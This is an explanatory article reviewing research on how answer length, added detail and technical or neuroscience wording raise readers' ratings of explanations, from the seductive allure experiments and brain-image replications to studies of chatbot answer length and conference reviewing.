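# How length, detail and technical vocabulary raise the judged quality of answers

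## What it means for length, detail or jargon to inflate a judgement

Readers tend to rate longer, more detailed or more technical explanations higher, and several experiments have found this even when the added material explains nothing. Psychologists have studied the tendency in persuasive messages, student essays and explanations of scientific findings. More recently, researchers have studied it in answers from chatbots, which use language models (AI systems that produce text) to write at whatever length and in whatever style a user asks for.

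Male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females, but they also bob faster when only another male is nearby. In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor gave readers several explanations of this. One was roughly that the males are seeking mates, head-bobbing is typical of the species in the mating season, and the males notice other males and bob more. This explanation is circular, meaning it only restates the finding it should explain. Another version kept the circular reasoning and added that aggressive behaviour goes with raised testosterone, which is true but doesn't explain why the males bob faster. The real reason is that males defend territory and treat other males as a threat. Across a set of such items, readers rated explanations somewhat higher when they included technical material like this. Psychologists call this rise in ratings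 from logically irrelevant scientific information the seductive allure effect.

### Three cues that travel together

A cue is a visible feature of an answer that a reader uses to infer its quality. Length is the number of words. Detail is the number of particulars, such as figures, names, steps and causes. Technical vocabulary, or jargon, means specialist words that ordinary words could replace without loss of content. The three are hard to separate in real answers, because adding particulars adds words, and the particulars of a technical subject usually have technical names.

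In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), an example meant to show length alone also adds detail and technical vocabulary. A ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise was rewritten as a 41-word version that specifies 30 minutes a day, names jogging and cycling, and replaces "stress" with a remark about cortisol. The paper's example of jargon, in which healthy blood pressure becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis", also gets longer, growing from nine words to fifteen.

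This is why a correlation between length and ratings in existing answers cannot show which cue raised the ratings. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead build pairs of answers. A language model rewrites an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrites the result to undo the change. Both members of the pair have then passed through the same rewriter and should differ mainly in that feature, although the study's own examples suggest that this is hard to achieve.

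Jargon poses a further difficulty because a specialist word may be the only word for the thing. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, had to withdraw an early analysis of machine-learning papers because its list of complex words was mostly the field's everyday vocabulary. The list therefore measured a paper's topic rather than its writing style.

### What the rater has to judge

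Experiments also measure different things. Some ask people how satisfying an explanation is or whether an answer is correct, and some measure whether a message changes the reader's opinion. Others collect pairwise preferences, in which raters pick the better of two answers. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, cite earlier work in which people's sense of understanding often had little to do with whether an explanation was accurate. So a cue that makes an explanation more satisfying does not necessarily make people more likely to believe it.

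In one persuasion experiment, length affected several of these measures differently within the same group of readers. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, had 120 students read an interview in which a speaker argued against preserving the environment. The arguments were either strong or weak, and took either about 160 words or about 75 to give essentially the same information. Length made no difference to how valid the students thought the message was. It made the speaker seem slightly more expert, though that result only just reached statistical significance. It also made the message more persuasive, but only to students who had earlier listed few facts or experiences of their own on the subject. When the arguments were strong, these students' average agreement with the speaker on a 15-point scale was 3.59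 after the short version and 4.92 after the long one. The evidence that length affected them differently from better-informed students is thin, because the overall test for that difference fell short of significance.

Asking people whether answers are correct can give yet another pattern. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals a chatbot's answers to 15 reasoning problems and asked whether each was right. The researchers estimated that people caught a wrong answer 25% of the time when it was short, 54% when it was medium-length and 31% when it was long, so trust did not rise steadily with length. But only seven of the answers were wrong, and length varied from one problem to another, so a few unusual problems could have produced this pattern.

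Raters comparing two answers can even prefer the worse one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a comparison of chatbots' clinical answers, found that winning answers were longer than losing ones, and that preference was associated with worse scores on the criteria that matter for safety.

### Equal quality, unequal cue

A cue inflates a judgement when it raises an answer's rating without changing its quality. Higher marks for long answers don't prove inflation, because the long answers may be better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a set of legal texts built to differ in quality, the better text was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original human comparisons, so a perfect judge and a judge who only counted words would have made almost identical choices.

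Experimenters usually address this problem by varying quality and the cue independently. They write a good and a bad explanation of the same finding, prepare each with and without the cue, and compare the four average ratings. The 2008 neuroscience experiment that gave the seductive allure effect its name used this design. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* reports that the good explanations in that experiment gave a mechanism, while the bad ones restated the result.

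Hopkins and colleagues applied the design to 24 findings from six sciences. Experts confirmed that the bad explanations explained nothing and that the technical additions contributed nothing further. The four versions of each item were within four words of each other in length, which controls for length. Each of the 259 participants rated six good and six bad explanations from −3 to +3. Participants saw either only versions with the technical material or only versions without it, so nobody could compare the two directly.

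Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53, a difference of 1.23 points. Explanations with the technical material averaged 1.26 and those without it 1.04, a difference of 0.22. Real quality therefore counted for more than five times as much as the cue. The averages hide an unevenness, however, which shows in the ratings of the 147 participants whom the researchers recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks:

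| | Without technical material | With technical material |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| Bad explanation | 0.52 | 0.99 |

The material barely changed the ratings of good explanations but raised those of bad ones by nearly half a point. This narrowed the gap between good and bad from 1.19 points to 0.81, so these raters distinguished the two less sharply. They still rated bad explanations with the material well below good ones without it. Among the 112 undergraduates in the study, the gap did not reliably narrow.

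Even the small average effect may not be reliable. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) reports three preregistered online experiments in which the advantage of adding irrelevant material from a more basic science did not appear.

There is also a dispute about whether quality was really equal. Meyer and Keil (2024), in *Circular but Suggestive*, argue that a circular sentence can help a reader without explaining anything. Their example is the statement that vocal cords change pitch by modulating the frequency of vibrations in the air. This is circular because changing pitch means changing that frequency, but a reader can still learn from it to look for something that could alter a vibration. On a 100-point scale of insight, participants rated such sentences about 12 points higher than plain circular ones. They rated sentences that named the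 actual mechanism (for vocal cords, throat muscles that stretch or shorten them) about 20 points higher than the plain circular ones. In a follow-up, people who found a technical circular sentence insightful also tended to say that it narrowed down the possible mechanisms, with a correlation of about 0.5. That fits the argument, but a simpler explanation would also fit, which is that people who like a sentence rate it highly on every scale. If Meyer and Keil are right, some of the apparent inflation is deserved, because these sentences give readers a useful hint.

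### When length is a reasonable guide

Wood and colleagues suggest that people may learn a rule that length implies strength if the strong arguments they meet in life are usually longer and more detailed than the weak ones. How reliable the rule is depends on its cue validity, which is how much more often the feature appears in good answers than in bad ones.

Suppose that half of all answers are good, and that 70% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones are long. Answers that are both good and long then make up 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of the total, and answers that are bad and long make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The probability that a long answer is good is

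0.35 / (0.35 + 0.20) ≈ 64%.

For a short answer, the same calculation gives 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30), or 33%. It is sensible for a reader who understands none of the content to judge by length, because accepting every long answer and rejecting every short one will make them right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

If bad answers become long as often as good ones do, the probability that a long answer is good drops to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.35), or 50%, and judging by length is no better than guessing. A reader can't detect the change from any single answer. One who still assumes 64% overestimates the probability by 14 percentage points for every long answer, and 70% of answers are now long.

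Real cues can be much stronger than the invented one. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, grouped 1,308 English essays by German and Swiss pupils according to their length and the scores trained raters had given them. The longest third included 218 of the 350 high-scoring essays and 15 of the 195 low-scoring ones. At those rates, if half of all essays were high-scoring and half low-scoring, a long essay would have about an 89% chance of being high-scoring.

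Fleckenstein and colleagues then removed the connection between length and quality by choosing 45 essays, five for each combination of three score levels and three lengths. They had 84 trainee teachers rate nine essays each on a scale from 0 to 5. Quality affected the ratings most, with averages rising from 1.81 for low-scoring essays to 3.77 for high-scoring ones. Short essays averaged 3.11 and long ones 2.70. If the original scores measured quality accurately, the trainees had no bias towards length and perhaps a bias against it. Those scores came from trained raters, who may themselves have rewarded length. In that case, a short essay with a score of 3 is better than a long essay with the same score, and the trainees were right to prefer it. The researchers think it more plausible that the trained raters were using length as an appropriate heuristic, at least in part, and that the trainees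 undervalued it.

Any experiment that crosses quality with a cue makes the cue equally common in good and bad answers, which sets the cue's validity to zero. Participants bring expectations from outside the experiment, where the validity may be well above zero, and nobody tells them that it has changed. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) traces the objection to such designs back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who held that psychological processes adapt to their environment. He wanted experimenters to draw their materials from that environment or preserve its properties.

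A higher rating for a longer or more technical answer in an experiment therefore does not by itself show whether the reader is making an error or a reasonable guess that happens to be wrong in that case. The two should differ in some respects. A reader who is guessing reasonably relies less on length when able to judge the content, as the better-informed students in the 1985 experiment seem to have done. Such a reader also gives length no more weight than its link to quality justifies (in the worked example, enough to go from 50% to 64%) and stops relying on it once it no longer predicts quality.

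### How good the cue is in practice

How well length indicates the quality of a chatbot's answer depends heavily on the task. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which tests AI systems on long legal research questions, models that wrote more also tended to get more questions fully right, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But the extra words were mostly headings, background and uncontested points, and the model with the second-best accuracy wrote some of the shortest answers. More capable models seem to have happened to write more, so the correlation is of little use for comparing two answers from the same model.

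*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) gives better evidence that length itself can raise scores, because the researchers kept the model fixed and changed only the instruction. When they asked two models for detailed instead of concise answers to clinical cases, the typical answer became three or four times as long and scores rose. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy a marking criterion, so the gain may reflect useful content or simply wider coverage.

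Elsewhere, the relation between length and accuracy changes or reverses. *AdversaRiskQA* (2026), which tests chatbots on questions containing false premises, found the lowest accuracy in answers under 200 characters and generally higher accuracy between 400 and 800. Within a family of models, the larger ones were usually more accurate and often briefer. On short factual questions, wrong answers tend to be longer, according to *The First Token Knows* (2026), so the rule from legal research would mislead a reader there.

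Validity can also change within a few years. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI assistance, but a lower chance among papers with them. The cue reversed here, whereas in the worked example it only became useless. But publication depends on reviewers' judgement, so some of the reversal could come from reviewers marking down prose that seemed machine-made to them.

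Zheng's study suggests that reviewers did adjust. It covers 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2025. At the start, an abstract one standard deviation richer in complex general vocabulary went with a rating 0.142 standard deviations higher. By the end, the figure was −0.015. Because the papers had also changed, Zheng compared the human reviews with reviews that one family of language models generated for papers from every year, using the same prompt and within a few months of 2025. In these machine reviews, the link between complex wording and ratings barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.082, which points to a change in the human reviewers. The comparison is imperfect because wording was measured only in abstracts, while the machine reviews drew on full papers. The human reviewers were also experts who could check the claims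 behind the prose. A lay rater, someone who judges an answer without training in its subject, has much less other evidence to use once the wording stops being informative.

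## Irrelevant neuroscience in psychological explanations

People who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know this when only half do. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. It is one of the 18 findings used in the original seductive allure experiment, which Weisberg, Keil and colleagues published in 2008 as *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*.

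The researchers wrote four explanations of each finding. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, reprint a lightly edited set for the curse of knowledge. In paraphrase:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The curse happens because people have trouble taking another person's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. | Brain scans indicate that the curse happens because of frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People have trouble taking another person's point of view and project their own knowledge onto others. |
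| Circular | The curse happens because people make more mistakes when judging what others know. They judge their own knowledge much better. | Brain scans indicate that the curse happens because of frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People make more mistakes when judging what others know. They judge their own knowledge much better. |

The sentence about the brain seems to give a cause, but it adds nothing to the explanation. Every mental process happens somewhere in the brain, and knowing that this one involves the frontal lobes doesn't explain why people guess too high rather than too low.

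Novices (81), students in a cognitive neuroscience class (22) and neuroscience experts (48) rated how satisfying the explanations were, from −3 to +3. Everyone rated both good and circular explanations. Each novice and expert saw either only explanations with neuroscience or only explanations without it. The class was too small to divide, so the students saw both kinds.

Novices, students and experts all preferred the good explanations. Väth and colleagues quote the study's averages as 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for circular ones. Adding neuroscience made circular explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Experts also found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

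The science blogger Neuroskeptic estimates in *Critiquing a Classic* that the added neuroscience raised ratings by about one point. If that gain went to the circular explanations, and about half the raters saw each version, then their ratings rose from roughly −0.8 (mildly dissatisfied) to roughly +0.2 (nearly indifferent). Readers still preferred the good explanations.

The experts' reaction makes sense if they could tell that the brain sentence explained nothing and rated the explanation lower for including it. But Neuroskeptic points out that the groups may have differed in more than their knowledge of neuroscience. The experts were about seven years older on average, and may also have had different education and interests.

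*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) describes a further problem, which comes from the wording of the explanations. In the plain circular version, the restatement comes straight after "because", where readers can easily see that it gives no reason. In the version with neuroscience, "because" introduces the brain circuits, and the restatement follows as a separate sentence. Readers may have liked this version better only because its circularity was harder to spot. That would also explain why adding neuroscience made only the circular explanations more appealing.

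### Repeating the experiment with cleaner wording

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues moved the neuroscience to the end of each explanation so that it no longer interrupted the argument. They also weakened the neuroscience claims. The explanation of the curse of knowledge, for example, no longer attributed the curse to a circuit in the frontal lobes, and mentioned only that self-knowledge engages that circuit. They told 91 undergraduates that the findings were solid and that only the explanations varied in quality.

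In this experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence of neuroscience raised ratings by 0.88 of a point on a seven-point scale, for both good and circular explanations. Replacing a circular explanation with a good one raised them slightly less, by 0.70.

For a second experiment, with 90 students, the researchers trimmed the brain sentences again to remove anything that might seem to explain the finding. The gain from neuroscience fell to 0.48 of a point, while the gain from real quality was 0.80. The trimming or the change of students may have caused the fall.

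Hidden circularity therefore can't fully explain the effect, and two other features of these experiments could have enlarged it. Every student rated explanations with and without neuroscience in the same booklet, which may have made the ones without it look bare. The explanations with neuroscience were also longer, and Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, found that length and neuroscience independently raise satisfaction.

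Skill at reasoning did little to stop students from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave the students logic problems and puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the second experiment, students who did well on these were better at telling good explanations from circular ones. Yet across several comparisons, only one weak correlation suggested that they were less swayed by neuroscience. Recognizing a circular argument is apparently a different skill from recognizing that a fact about the brain is irrelevant.

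*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports five online experiments, with 797 people in total, that repeated the 2008 comparison for circular explanations. Different people rated the versions with and without neuroscience, so nobody could compare the two. Adding neuroscience raised the average rating in all five experiments, by 0.16 to 0.45 points. Pooling these results with the original gave a gain of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). The effect replicated, but it was well under half the size that Neuroskeptic read from the original.

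A student project failed to replicate a related 2016 study by Hopkins and colleagues, which tested whether irrelevant information from more basic sciences makes explanations seem better. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that the students found no reliable benefit from the irrelevant information. They also found no reliable preference for good explanations over bad ones, a particularly strong effect in the original study. The project was therefore probably too small or too noisy to provide much evidence about the smaller effect of irrelevant information.

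### Students who preferred the explanation without neuroscience

A result from Göttingen is harder to dismiss, because it rests on 887 people and runs the other way. Every year from 2008 to 2022, apart from two pandemic years that the researchers left out, biology and biochemistry students in a course on good scientific practice drew a slip of paper with one of the four curse-of-knowledge explanations. Each student rated only that one, from −2 to +2. Väth and colleagues report these averages:

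| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Circular explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience lowered these undergraduates' rating of the good explanation by more than half a point and barely raised their rating of the circular one. They reacted to the good explanation much as the 2008 experts had reacted to good explanations in general.

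The wording may be partly responsible. In the good version with neuroscience, "because" again introduces the brain circuits, and the real reason follows like an aside. Wording that hides the emptiness of a circular explanation could also hide the merit of a good one. Väth and colleagues don't test this, but they report that classes differed a great deal from year to year, which they attribute mainly to chance, and that the pattern settled only after about 400 ratings. Several of the experiments described above had fewer than 200 participants.

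The classroom result concerns only one of the 18 findings, so Väth and colleagues then ran an online study of all 18. In it, 430 participants aged 16 to 83 gave 1,624 ratings on a scale from −3 to +3. Most participants rated four findings, each with a different type of explanation. Good explanations averaged 0.89 and circular ones 0.20.

Here the neuroscience did not reliably favour circular explanations over good ones. Its effect depended on the rater's training, which participants reported on a six-step scale running from 0 (no high school diploma) to 5 (a research or teaching post in neuroscience or a related field). The researchers' statistical model estimates the odds that a rating will be above any given point on the scale. From its published coefficients, adding neuroscience multiplies those odds by

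exp(0.326 − 0.446 × (level − 2.22) / 1.45).

At each level of training, this works out as follows:

| Level | Training | Raters | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No high school diploma | 37 | 2.7 |
| 1 | High school diploma | 124 | 2.0 |
| 2 | General university degree | 112 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Degree in natural sciences | 73 | 1.1 |
| 4 | PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | 0.8 |
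| 5 | Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | 0.6 |

In the same model, replacing a circular explanation with a good one multiplied the odds by exp(0.70), or about 2.0, whatever the rater's training. Adding an irrelevant sentence about the brain raised the odds by about as much among people with only a high school diploma, but lowered them among people who worked in the field.

The model assumes that the effect changes by the same amount at each step, so these figures are smoother than the data behind them, and the top and bottom rows depend heavily on that assumption. Raters with more training probably also differed from the others in age and general education, a problem Neuroskeptic also raised about the 2008 groups.

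Experts resisted the irrelevant neuroscience but were not clearly better at recognizing circular explanations. The gap between ratings of good and circular explanations did not reliably widen with expertise, and some people with years in academia gave circular explanations a 2 or a 3.

Ratings also depended heavily on which finding was being explained. In the model, the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated of the 18 findings was more than twice the gap between good and circular explanations. Online participants with roughly the same education as the Göttingen students also gave the curse of knowledge its highest ratings when the explanation was good and contained no neuroscience. The classroom result is therefore probably due more to the choice of that finding than to the classroom setting.

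### Pictures of brains

The claim that brain images make research more believable has held up less well than the claim about text. It comes from *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008), in which 156 students read three invented news articles with flawed reasoning. One article concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability, on the grounds that television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each article came with a brain image, a bar graph or no picture, and students rated on a four-point scale whether its scientific reasoning made sense. They rated articles with a brain image highest, an effect of 0.26 standard deviations.

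Brain images also had an advantage in two further experiments. In one, 128 students saw articles with either a brain image or a less recognisable coloured map of brain activity. The brain image had an advantage of 0.20, which narrowly missed significance on the usual two-sided test. The largest effect, 0.40, was in the other experiment, where 108 students read a real BBC article on using brain scans to detect criminals. Those who saw a brain image agreed more strongly that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector.

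Some of the preference for brain images over bar graphs may have been reasonable. The bar graph in the television article showed only total activity in the temporal lobe, while the brain image also showed that the active patches had similar shapes and positions. The article based its argument on the similarity between the two patterns of activity, so the image gave readers slightly more evidence for the conclusion.

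Michael and colleagues repeated the BBC experiment ten times, with 1,971 people. They had planned to build on the finding, but turned to replication when they had trouble reproducing it. They pooled their results with the original ones and estimated that the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment.

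Hook and Farah (2013), in *Look Again*, compared brain scans with photographs and bar charts in three experiments with 988 people. The scans did not make the research seem more credible in any of the experiments. They made it seem more interesting in the smallest experiment, but not in the two larger ones.

In *Fooled By the Brain*, Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013) found no effect of brain images in four experiments, but did find one in a fifth, which let people compare brain images with other graphics. The image raised ratings by about half a standard deviation when people had already seen a version without it, but had no effect when they saw it first. Baker, Ware and colleagues (2017) also conclude in a later review, *Making Sense of Research on the Neuroimage Bias*, that the bias appears only under certain circumstances. Such comparisons are unusual outside the laboratory, since few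 readers see the same news article with two different pictures. A courtroom, where two sides present competing evidence, might come closer.

Words about the brain seem to persuade readers when pictures don't. Michael and colleagues suggest that this is because the news article already contained neuroscience, so the text may have persuaded readers before the image could add anything. The results from Fernandez-Duque and colleagues fit this explanation. The brain sentence alone added 0.88 of a point, and including a brain image as well added only another 0.05. But these experiments placed images beside text that already discussed the brain, so they don't show what effect an image would have next to a purely psychological explanation.

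### A small average and a wide spread

A meta-analysis cited by Väth and colleagues combines 60 experiments from 28 publications, covering text, images and mock trials. It includes only lay raters, defined as people without a degree in a relevant subject. On average, neuroscience raised their judgements by 0.25 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.31. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating with neuroscience would be higher than about 60% of the ratings without it, compared with 50% if neuroscience had no effect.

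Results varied a lot, and about 87% of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72, so neuroscience might lower ratings in one setting and raise them substantially in another. Without eight outlying experiments, the average effect drops to 0.20 and the plausible range narrows to 0.00–0.40.

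When an experiment had several neuroscience conditions, the analysts used the strongest one, which tends to make the average effect look larger. They also averaged over good and circular explanations, which would dilute an effect limited to circular ones. Small experiments with weak or negative results seem to be missing from the published record. The analysts knew of four unpublished studies, and only one had found a significant effect.

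Text had a stronger effect than images, as Michael and colleagues' two sets of replications would suggest. The average effect was 0.28 in experiments where the same people judged material with and without neuroscience, and 0.18 where different people judged each kind. These figures and those below exclude the eight outliers. The second design is closer to ordinary reading when someone sees only a single explanation.

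The effect also depended on what the experimenters asked. When different people judged each version, the effect was 0.28 for ratings of satisfaction, quality or felt understanding, but only 0.09 for whether the material was convincing. Results from mock trials were mixed. A mock juror may take evidence of brain damage to mean that a defendant is less to blame but also more dangerous. These two judgments can cancel out in a verdict, so a null result doesn't show that jurors ignored the neuroscience.

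The analysts noticed the difference between the results for satisfaction and convincingness only after looking at the data. It also overlaps with the difference between text and images, because 11 of the 18 experiments on convincingness are the original BBC experiment and Michael and colleagues' ten repeats of it. An experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) gives cleaner evidence because participants answered several questions about the same material. Adding neuroscience did not make the material more convincing, and it improved ratings of its quality only modestly. It raised how well people felt they understood the material by 0.94 standard deviations, but they were no better at finding the flaw in the research described.

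## Separating the effect of length from the effect of scientific content

Because the added brain sentences also made explanations longer, Weisberg and colleagues designed their 2015 study to measure the two effects separately. They cite earlier work by Kikas (2003) on university students' ideas about physical phenomena as evidence that people prefer longer explanations even when the extra length doesn't improve them.

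To separate the two effects, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues lengthened the explanations without neuroscience by adding sentences from social science. But a sentence from an unrelated field might look out of place and lower their ratings, which would make neuroscience seem more attractive than it is. Weisberg and colleagues therefore padded the plain explanations with ordinary psychological wording, and cut the neuroscience explanations to the length of the original plain ones.

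### Long and short versions of the same explanation

The researchers used four of the 18 findings from 2008. In one, men did better than women on spatial reasoning tasks and had also played more sports as children. The *Full Stimulus Set for Study 1* contains every version of the explanations. In paraphrase, the circular ones for this finding were:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Without neuroscience | Women's worse performance explains the difference. | A close look at the participants' backgrounds and results indicates that women's worse performance leads to different kinds of spatial reasoning. This explains the difference. |
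| With neuroscience | Scans of a brain area used in spatial tasks indicate that women's worse performance explains the difference. | Scans of a brain area used in spatial tasks indicate that women's worse performance leads to different kinds of brain response. This explains the difference. |

The good explanations replaced women's worse performance with the difference in childhood sports.

The participants were 204 undergraduates and 177 online workers. Each person saw only one of the four combinations of length and neuroscience, and rated one explanation of each finding on a scale from −3 to +3. Software chose at random whether each explanation was good or circular.

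These groups add up to 381 people, but the number in the paper's abstract is 322, and Weisberg and colleagues don't explain the gap. The abstract probably leaves out people who, by chance, saw only good explanations or only circular ones, which would account for most of the difference. With four randomly chosen explanations each, about one person in eight should fall into this group, and 47 people did. Leaving them out gives 334, still 12 too many, but the same subtraction in the paper's third study gives exactly the number in the abstract (170 − 11 = 159). The researchers kept people who saw only one kind in their analyses, so the averages below seem to come from all 381.

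| | Higher average | Lower average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Long: 0.34 | Short: 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Neuroscience | With: 0.34 | Without: 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Quality | Good: 0.58 | Circular: −0.13 | 0.71 |

Quality had about three times the effect of either length or neuroscience. The effects of length and neuroscience were both statistically significant but imprecise, and each could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.4 points.

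Adding neuroscience raised ratings by about as much in short explanations as in long ones, so the effects of length and neuroscience are additive. For these readers, the 2008 comparison between short explanations without neuroscience and long ones with it would give a difference of about 0.45 points, roughly half of it due to length. Length and neuroscience together raised ratings less than the real quality of the explanation did.

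The effects differ greatly between the four findings, which the averages don't show. Doubling the coefficients that Weisberg and colleagues report for each finding gives the approximate effects in rating points. An asterisk marks the statistically significant effects.

| Finding | Words in the good explanation without neuroscience | Effect of length | Effect of neuroscience | Effect of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
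| Babies look longer when a doll is missing | 42 or 62 | 0.08 | 0.44* | 1.38* |
| People miss the second of two pictures shown close together | 31 or 57 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.88* |
| Men do better at spatial reasoning | 18 or 38 | 0.34 | 0.68* | 0.46* |
| People respond similarly to imagined and visible objects | 23 or 31 | 0.38* | −0.20 | 0.16 |

Length had a clear effect for only one of the four findings and a borderline effect for another. The effect was not larger where the researchers had added more words. The explanation about imagined objects grew by only eight words and showed the largest effect, while the one about missed pictures grew by 26 and showed almost none. However, four findings are too few to establish a pattern, and these differences could be due to chance.

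The padding in all four long explanations without neuroscience also mentions some data or analysis that the short ones leave out. Readers may therefore have responded partly to the suggestion that researchers had evidence, not just to the added length.

The lengths didn't match perfectly either. For spatial reasoning, the finding where neuroscience had its largest effect, the short circular explanation had 18 words without neuroscience and 26 with it. But the mismatch can't explain the whole result, because the short explanations about babies matched to within a word and neuroscience still raised their ratings.

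Only women preferred the longer explanations. They rated long ones 0.38 on average and short ones −0.03, while men rated long ones 0.27 and short ones 0.33. The researchers had not expected this difference and offer no explanation for it. It could be due to chance, but it is another reason not to treat 0.22 points as a general measure of how much people like length.

### Choosing between two explanations

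In a second study, Weisberg and colleagues showed 260 people a good explanation and a circular one side by side and asked which was more satisfying, or whether the two were equal. All the explanations were short, so the circular ones couldn't gain from being much longer.

People chose the good explanation 63.5% of the time when neither explanation mentioned the brain and 72.0% when both did, but 51.7% when only the circular one did. The remaining choices include answers of "equal", so some people in the last case may have failed to notice the difference rather than preferred the circular explanation.

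The fall came mainly from the undergraduates. Among the online workers, putting neuroscience in the circular explanation made no reliable difference compared with leaving it out of both. When explaining their four choices, undergraduates cited the brain in an explanation's favour 0.62 times on average, compared with 0.31 for online workers. One participant thought an explanation seemed "more factual because it is talking about brain parts". Others objected that naming the frontal lobes only tells the reader where something happens. The undergraduates may have given neuroscience more weight because they were studying psychology, which would fit the 2008 result that a neuroscience class did not protect students from the effect.

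### Technical terms and plain references to the brain

Neuroscience explanations usually contain technical terms, and readers may like the explanations because of those terms. In a third study, the researchers wrote short explanations that mentioned the brain in either plain or technical language. For example, the plain ones referred to "brain scans" and a brain region involved in maths, and the technical ones to "fMRI scans" and the parietal lobe. The researchers had 170 people rate one kind or the other, and compared the ratings with those of the 90 people in the first study who had read short explanations without neuroscience.

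Explanations that mentioned the brain averaged 0.29, compared with −0.03 for those that didn't. Of the explanations that mentioned the brain, those with technical terms also averaged 0.29, so the terms seem to have added nothing. The quality of the explanations again made a difference of 0.71 points.

The comparison between technical and plain wording is fair, because the software assigned people to one or the other at random. But it could easily have missed a small effect. Individual ratings varied so much that the margin of error on the difference is at least 0.3 points either way, which is more than the effect of length in the first study. The two versions also differed very little in wording, and "brain scans" already sounds scientific. The result therefore rules out a large benefit from these particular terms, but provides little evidence about jargon in other fields.

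The comparison with explanations that didn't mention the brain is weaker because the people who read those explanations were in a different study, where they didn't have to justify their ratings. The researchers also excluded 50 people from the third study for failing an attention test that the first study didn't include.

### Why the brain might be special

Neither length nor technical terms seem to explain all of the effect, so the subject of the added sentence probably matters too. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested two possible reasons. Readers may be impressed by any prestigious science, or they may believe that the brain best explains what the mind does. If prestige is the reason, genetics or physics should raise ratings about as much as neuroscience does.

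The researchers therefore compared sentences from neuroscience, social science and "hard" sciences such as genetics, physics and computing. For one finding, about mental rotation (the ability to imagine an object turning), they used three sentences that do not explain it. The neuroscience sentence mentioned activity in two areas of the brain, the hard-science sentence mentioned a gene whose variants are associated with performance on the task, and the social-science sentence mentioned an effect of industrialization on how people perceive complex objects.

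Their second experiment compared neuroscience with social science as well as with no addition. The third, with 96 students, and the fourth, with 108 students at another university, included all three kinds of science. The differences on a seven-point scale were:

| | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience over social science | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Neuroscience over hard science | not tested | 0.33 | 0.36 |
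| Hard science over social science | not tested | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Good over circular explanations | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.54 |

Prestige seems to explain little of this. The students admired the natural sciences far more than the social sciences, but natural science sentences had only a small advantage over social science sentences in one experiment and none in the other. Neuroscience sentences did better than both in each experiment.

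These experiments also give a second estimate of the effect of length. In the second experiment, adding a sentence of social science raised ratings by 0.18 points compared with adding nothing. That gain was not statistically significant, but it is close to the 0.22 points that Weisberg and colleagues found for length. Length might therefore account for a little over a third of the 0.48-point gain from neuroscience in the same experiment.

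Fernandez-Duque and colleagues conclude that people see the brain as the engine of the mind, so a sentence about the brain seems to give a cause even when it doesn't. But the neuroscience sentences may simply have been more relevant to the subject. Brain activity during mental rotation is more obviously connected to mental rotation than industrialization is.

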